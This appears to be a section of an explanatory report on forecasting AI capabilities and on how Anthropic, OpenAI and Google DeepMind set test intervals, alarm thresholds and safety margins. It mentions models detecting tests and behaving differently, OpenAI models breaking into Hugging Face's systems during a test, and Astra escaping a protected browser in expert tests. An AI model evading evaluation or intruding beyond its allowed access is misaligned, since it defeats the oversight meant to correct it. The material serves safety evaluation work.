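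Forecasters misjudged this progress as well. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that standard AI models could overtake its community by April, but in May the models were still only approaching that level. In early summer, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Bots took the top two places in September, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the result a good deal.

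The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other main comparison, ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that in October 2025 superforecasters were still modestly ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model tested, which had a Brier score of 0.101. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

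Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. The institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions, and it admits that these estimates get less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasters see the current market price, which is itself a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. None demonstrably did better, including the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median. If AI systems and superforecasters score about the same on these questions, it may only be because both stay close to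 the market price.

### Whether AI systems can forecast AI

This general skill does not seem to extend to AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated that progress. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that prompting a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

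In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned each advance into up to four kinds of question and scored the models on advances that came after the models' training data ended.

The models did best when they had to pick the method behind an advance from four options. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, and no model did better than 53%. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by nine and a half months for GPT-5.4 and three years for the older GPT-4o.

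The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence about foresight than it looks. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, which it might have read about, and that was hardly any better than its score on later ones. Many of the questions depend on fine details. One was about whether certain drugs would strengthen the effect of morphine in mice without worsening its side effects, and it was paired with a version of the same claim that the researchers had altered to make it false. A model could fail at such questions and still be good at predicting the general direction of a field.

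Part of the lateness comes from how the researchers chose the events. All of them had happened by March 2026, so a forecast could be years too late but only a little too early. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that advances of some kind take one to five years, and always predicts three. If the test includes only advances that arrived within two years, every forecast will look too late.

Letting the models search for material from before the cutoff improved their answers but did not remove the errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the past isn't enough. The Metaculus bots might do better, because they use elaborate forecasting programs that these models did not have.

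Language models have done better at forecasting AI when the question was narrow and they had good records to work from, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests on training curves.

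## Testing models when forecasts are uncertain

Developers can prepare for a dangerous ability without knowing when it will arrive. They can test their models often and act while the results are still some way below the level that worries them. They still need a forecast, but only of how much a model could improve before the next test.

### From a threshold to an alarm

Several AI companies have written this procedure into safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. It has five steps:

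1. Name a dangerous capability and work out who could do harm with it, and how.
2. Set a threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
3. Build easier tests that a model should pass before it reaches the threshold, such as questions about fixing problems in laboratory work.
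4. Run the tests at set intervals of compute or time.
5. When a model passes them, strengthen security and safeguards before it reaches the threshold itself.

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) gave figures for the fourth step. It aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that does the same job with half the operations counts as doubling effective compute. The three-month interval covers gains from fine-tuning, which takes little compute. Google DeepMind also planned to set each test's pass mark low enough to leave a "safety buffer" for whatever a model might gain before the next round.

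### How wide the margin has to be

The margin depends on how fast models improve and how long the company takes to respond. Suppose a company measures an ability as a time horizon that doubles every *T* months, and sets its threshold at *H* hours. If *t* months can pass between one test and the moment when the safeguards prompted by the next test are ready, the alarm has to go off at

$$h_{\text{alarm}} = H \times 2^{-t/T}$$

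In this example, the threshold is 40 hours. The company starts a round of tests every six months and needs two months to run them and put safeguards in place. A model that falls just short of the alarm level in one round can keep improving for eight months, so *t* is 8.

| Assumption about progress | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 6.5 months | 17 hours |
| Every 4 months | 10 hours |
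| Every 3 months | 6 hours |
| Every 4 months, and one model arrives 7 months ahead of trend | 3 hours |

Doubling times of 6.5 and 3 months are close to the slowest and fastest that METR estimated from the same series of models. A company that believed the slower estimate would set its alarm at 17 hours. If the faster estimate was right, a model could pass the 40-hour threshold less than four months after reaching the alarm level, possibly before anyone tested it again.

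The last row allows for a jump like that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI put about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the step up to this model was larger than those between earlier releases, so it gives experience with earlier models less weight. But if no jump comes, a wide margin brings in restrictions too early. At a doubling time of four months, a model takes 15 months to get from 3 hours to 40. The company needed only eight, so it would have spent seven months under restrictions it could have postponed.

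Testing more often also helps. At the four-month doubling time, testing every three months instead of every six raises the alarm level from 10 hours to 17. If the interval is measured in effective compute instead of months, tests come sooner when progress speeds up. In an example Anthropic uses to define its terms, a year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, which together make nine times the effective compute. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. It would take about five if effective compute grew 81-fold in a year.

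Setting a margin in test points is harder. Under the illustrative formulas used earlier to turn compute into accuracy, a model trained with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP scores 25%. Three successive sixfold increases in compute raise the score to 27%, 37% and 55%. A company that had seen only the first increase might think five points was a safe margin, but the next would add ten. The third step is meant to solve this problem by using an easier test, on which scores start to climb sooner.

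### How three companies use forecasts

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a sixfold buffer, according to the change log in the 2026 version. In October 2024 the company replaced this numerical margin with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models' results, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. At the same time it lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months of post-training improvements to six, because testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

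In the current version, in force since July 2026, Anthropic goes further and says that it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies on written arguments about risk rather than a list of tests. It publishes these arguments every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models.

Anthropic's experience with biology helps explain the change. The announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. In the formula above, a slow test makes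 *t* larger.

Anthropic does use a trend as a threshold for one ability, automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count it as crossed if the company saw or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seemed likely to speed up further. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is roughly twofold, but its range is too wide to show whether the company is above or below that rate.

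Under OpenAI's framework, forecasts can trigger safeguards and tests before a model is released. The framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. A group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence. Models that have reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, require extra safeguards during development. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, staff choose a checkpoint during training and test it. The framework doesn't specify how to make these forecasts, or how likely a model must be to reach Critical before the extra safeguards are required.

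OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, which is a reason to leave a margin even if the model never changes.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the idea of a safety buffer. It defines "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Staff may test more often or move these thresholds if progress speeds up. They can also move a threshold after a model has reached it, if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, but a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to make that judgment.

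| Company | When it tests or reports | Margin | Use of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports every 3–6 months, plus analyses of much stronger models | No fixed size since 2024 | Doubled rate of progress is one threshold for automated research |
| OpenAI | Before covered releases, and during development if forecasts justify it | Results count as a lower bound | A forecast of Critical is enough to require safeguards |
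| Google DeepMind | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after substantial changes | Adjustable alert thresholds | Rate of progress determines the buffer |

All three companies now rely more on judgment than on fixed numbers. This lets them respond to new evidence, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they left a large enough safety margin. Outsiders could have compared a fixed prediction, such as a sixfold buffer, with the results.

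### Asking forecasters when a model will pass

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could acquire resources and keep itself running without people) and self-reasoning (whether it could reason about its own situation and change it). They found no strong dangerous abilities, but some early signs. They also asked professional forecasters when AI systems would reach particular results on the tests. The median forecasts ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

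For the self-proliferation tasks, which the models mostly failed, the researchers needed a measure that could show progress before the first success. They split the tasks into milestones and estimated how much help a model needed from a human expert. If the expert has to look through *N* of the model's suggestions to find one that works, choosing it supplies log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information. Over a whole task the help adds up to

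$$\text{bits} = \sum_i \log_2 N_i$$

A model that needs the best of 8 suggestions at one step and the best of 64 at another requires 3 + 6 = 9 bits of help. If its successor requires only 4 bits, the successor is better at the task, even though neither model would complete it without help. A forecaster can extend that trend.

When a test is paired with a forecast, the result will show who was right. The range of forecast dates is too wide for setting a six-month margin, but it can help a company decide how soon to start work that takes years, such as protecting its models from theft. In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that it intended to forecast when models would reach its critical levels.

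### Astra and the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level. A model is at Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person's guidance, it can find previously unknown weaknesses of all degrees of severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets without a person's guidance, given only a general goal.

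OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The pause was also a response to a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test.

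On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared that Astra had reached the level. Its evidence came from three sources:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had taken full control in about half of the cases. Astra might have met some of the answers in training, and a perfect score can't show how far beyond the test a model has gone.
- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious weaknesses that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two weaknesses that nobody had known about.
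- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The second and third results are strong evidence of a new level of skill, but less direct evidence that it extends to "many" systems, because they concern at most two browsers and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge that the skill would carry over to others. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research, told reporters that Astra could do this across many well-protected systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Results from a later, specialised model make this more plausible. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical too, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model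 had helped to develop exploits for 948 weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

The case is mixed evidence for the procedure. OpenAI acted before it had proof, which is the purpose of a margin, and within four weeks its own further tests had confirmed the suspicion. But the warning came from a model that already existed and probably already had the ability. The announcements mention no forecast from before those tests. The framework's two levels may have made a forecast harder to produce. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol was High as well, so the ratings showed no trend even if the scores behind them were rising fast.

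OpenAI also seems to have had less time than it had planned for. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise it. The 2025 text calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI instead delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

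### Estimating rare behaviour from a small test

Even a thorough test covers far fewer requests than a popular model receives in a day. If a model gives no harmful answer to *n* independent test requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 requests with no harmful answer, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or three million harmful answers per billion requests.

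Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by estimating *p*, the probability that the model gives the harmful answer to each request, even if it never did so during the test. For a particular piece of text, they can calculate *p* directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without making a million attempts. For most requests *p* is tiny, but the forecast depends on the few requests where it is highest.

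They convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records, suggests a simple shape for the upper end of the scores. The share of requests with a score above *ψ* should follow

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

with *a* negative. The highest score among *n* requests lies roughly where that share equals 1/*n*. Solving for the probability gives a power law:

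$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

where *k* is −1/*a* and *A* is *e<sup>b/a</sup>*. This is the same shape as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding results, with the number of requests in place of compute.

Suppose the worst of 100 test requests has a *p* of 6 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has about 1 in 8,000. Then *k* is about 0.125, and the forecasts are:

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
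|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

A company that ran each of its 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly not see the harmful answer. But the fitted curve suggests that a million requests will include one that gets the harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours that included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and acting to gain power. The forecasts worked for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of requests. A developer can use the method to decide whether a model needs more work before release, but it needs the finished model and test requests that resemble the ones users will send. People who want a harmful answer will search for wordings that produce one, so the worst request among a million from ordinary users may be much milder than the worst among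 a million from attackers.

### Rating what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a model will succeed at tasks outside a test, based on what those tasks require. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and written descriptions define its levels. Most questions fall between 0 and 5.

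The researchers had a language model use these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and gave the questions to 15 language models. They then measured how each model's success rate fell as each demand rose. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles a time horizon, but with 18 measures of difficulty instead of one. They also trained a separate program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly.

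The predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. Comparing the method with others is more informative. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, predictions based on the ratings were better than those from programs that worked from the text of the questions. Those programs had presumably learned what the familiar tests looked like, which helped less when the wording and subject changed.

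The ratings can also show that a warning test is badly chosen. Suppose an attack requires level 5 planning and level 3 knowledge, while the test meant to warn of it requires level 2 planning and level 4 knowledge. A model could then fail the test for lack of knowledge but still be able to carry out the attack.

Zhou and colleagues predicted how existing models would do on new tasks. To forecast a future model, a forecaster would first have to predict its 18 abilities, perhaps from trends on each scale. The forecaster could then use a dangerous task's ratings to estimate the model's chance of success, even if no model had attempted the task. The estimate's accuracy would depend on whether the scales cover what makes the task hard. The scales describe single questions, so they may leave out much of the difficulty of an attack that takes days.

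### Abilities that nobody is testing for

Companies also have to decide which dangers to test for, and their choices differ. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm, and now handles it through other policies. A sudden gain in persuasion could therefore trigger a response under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's. One of OpenAI's criteria for closely tracking a capability is that staff can measure it. This makes the rules workable, but a danger may be hard to measure because it is new.

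Anthropic gave a similar reason for moving away from fixed tests, saying that they can miss emerging risks. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a reassuring result can be misleading even when the test covers the right danger.

Companies can partly make up for the gaps in their lists by tracking their models' general ability. When Google DeepMind decides whether a new version of a model needs another full assessment, it considers the version's results on general benchmarks as well as the model's size and origin. A large gain in general ability is a reason to have experts look for new dangers without a fixed list of tasks. A gain confined to one untested skill would barely change those benchmarks, so the company might first learn of it from users.
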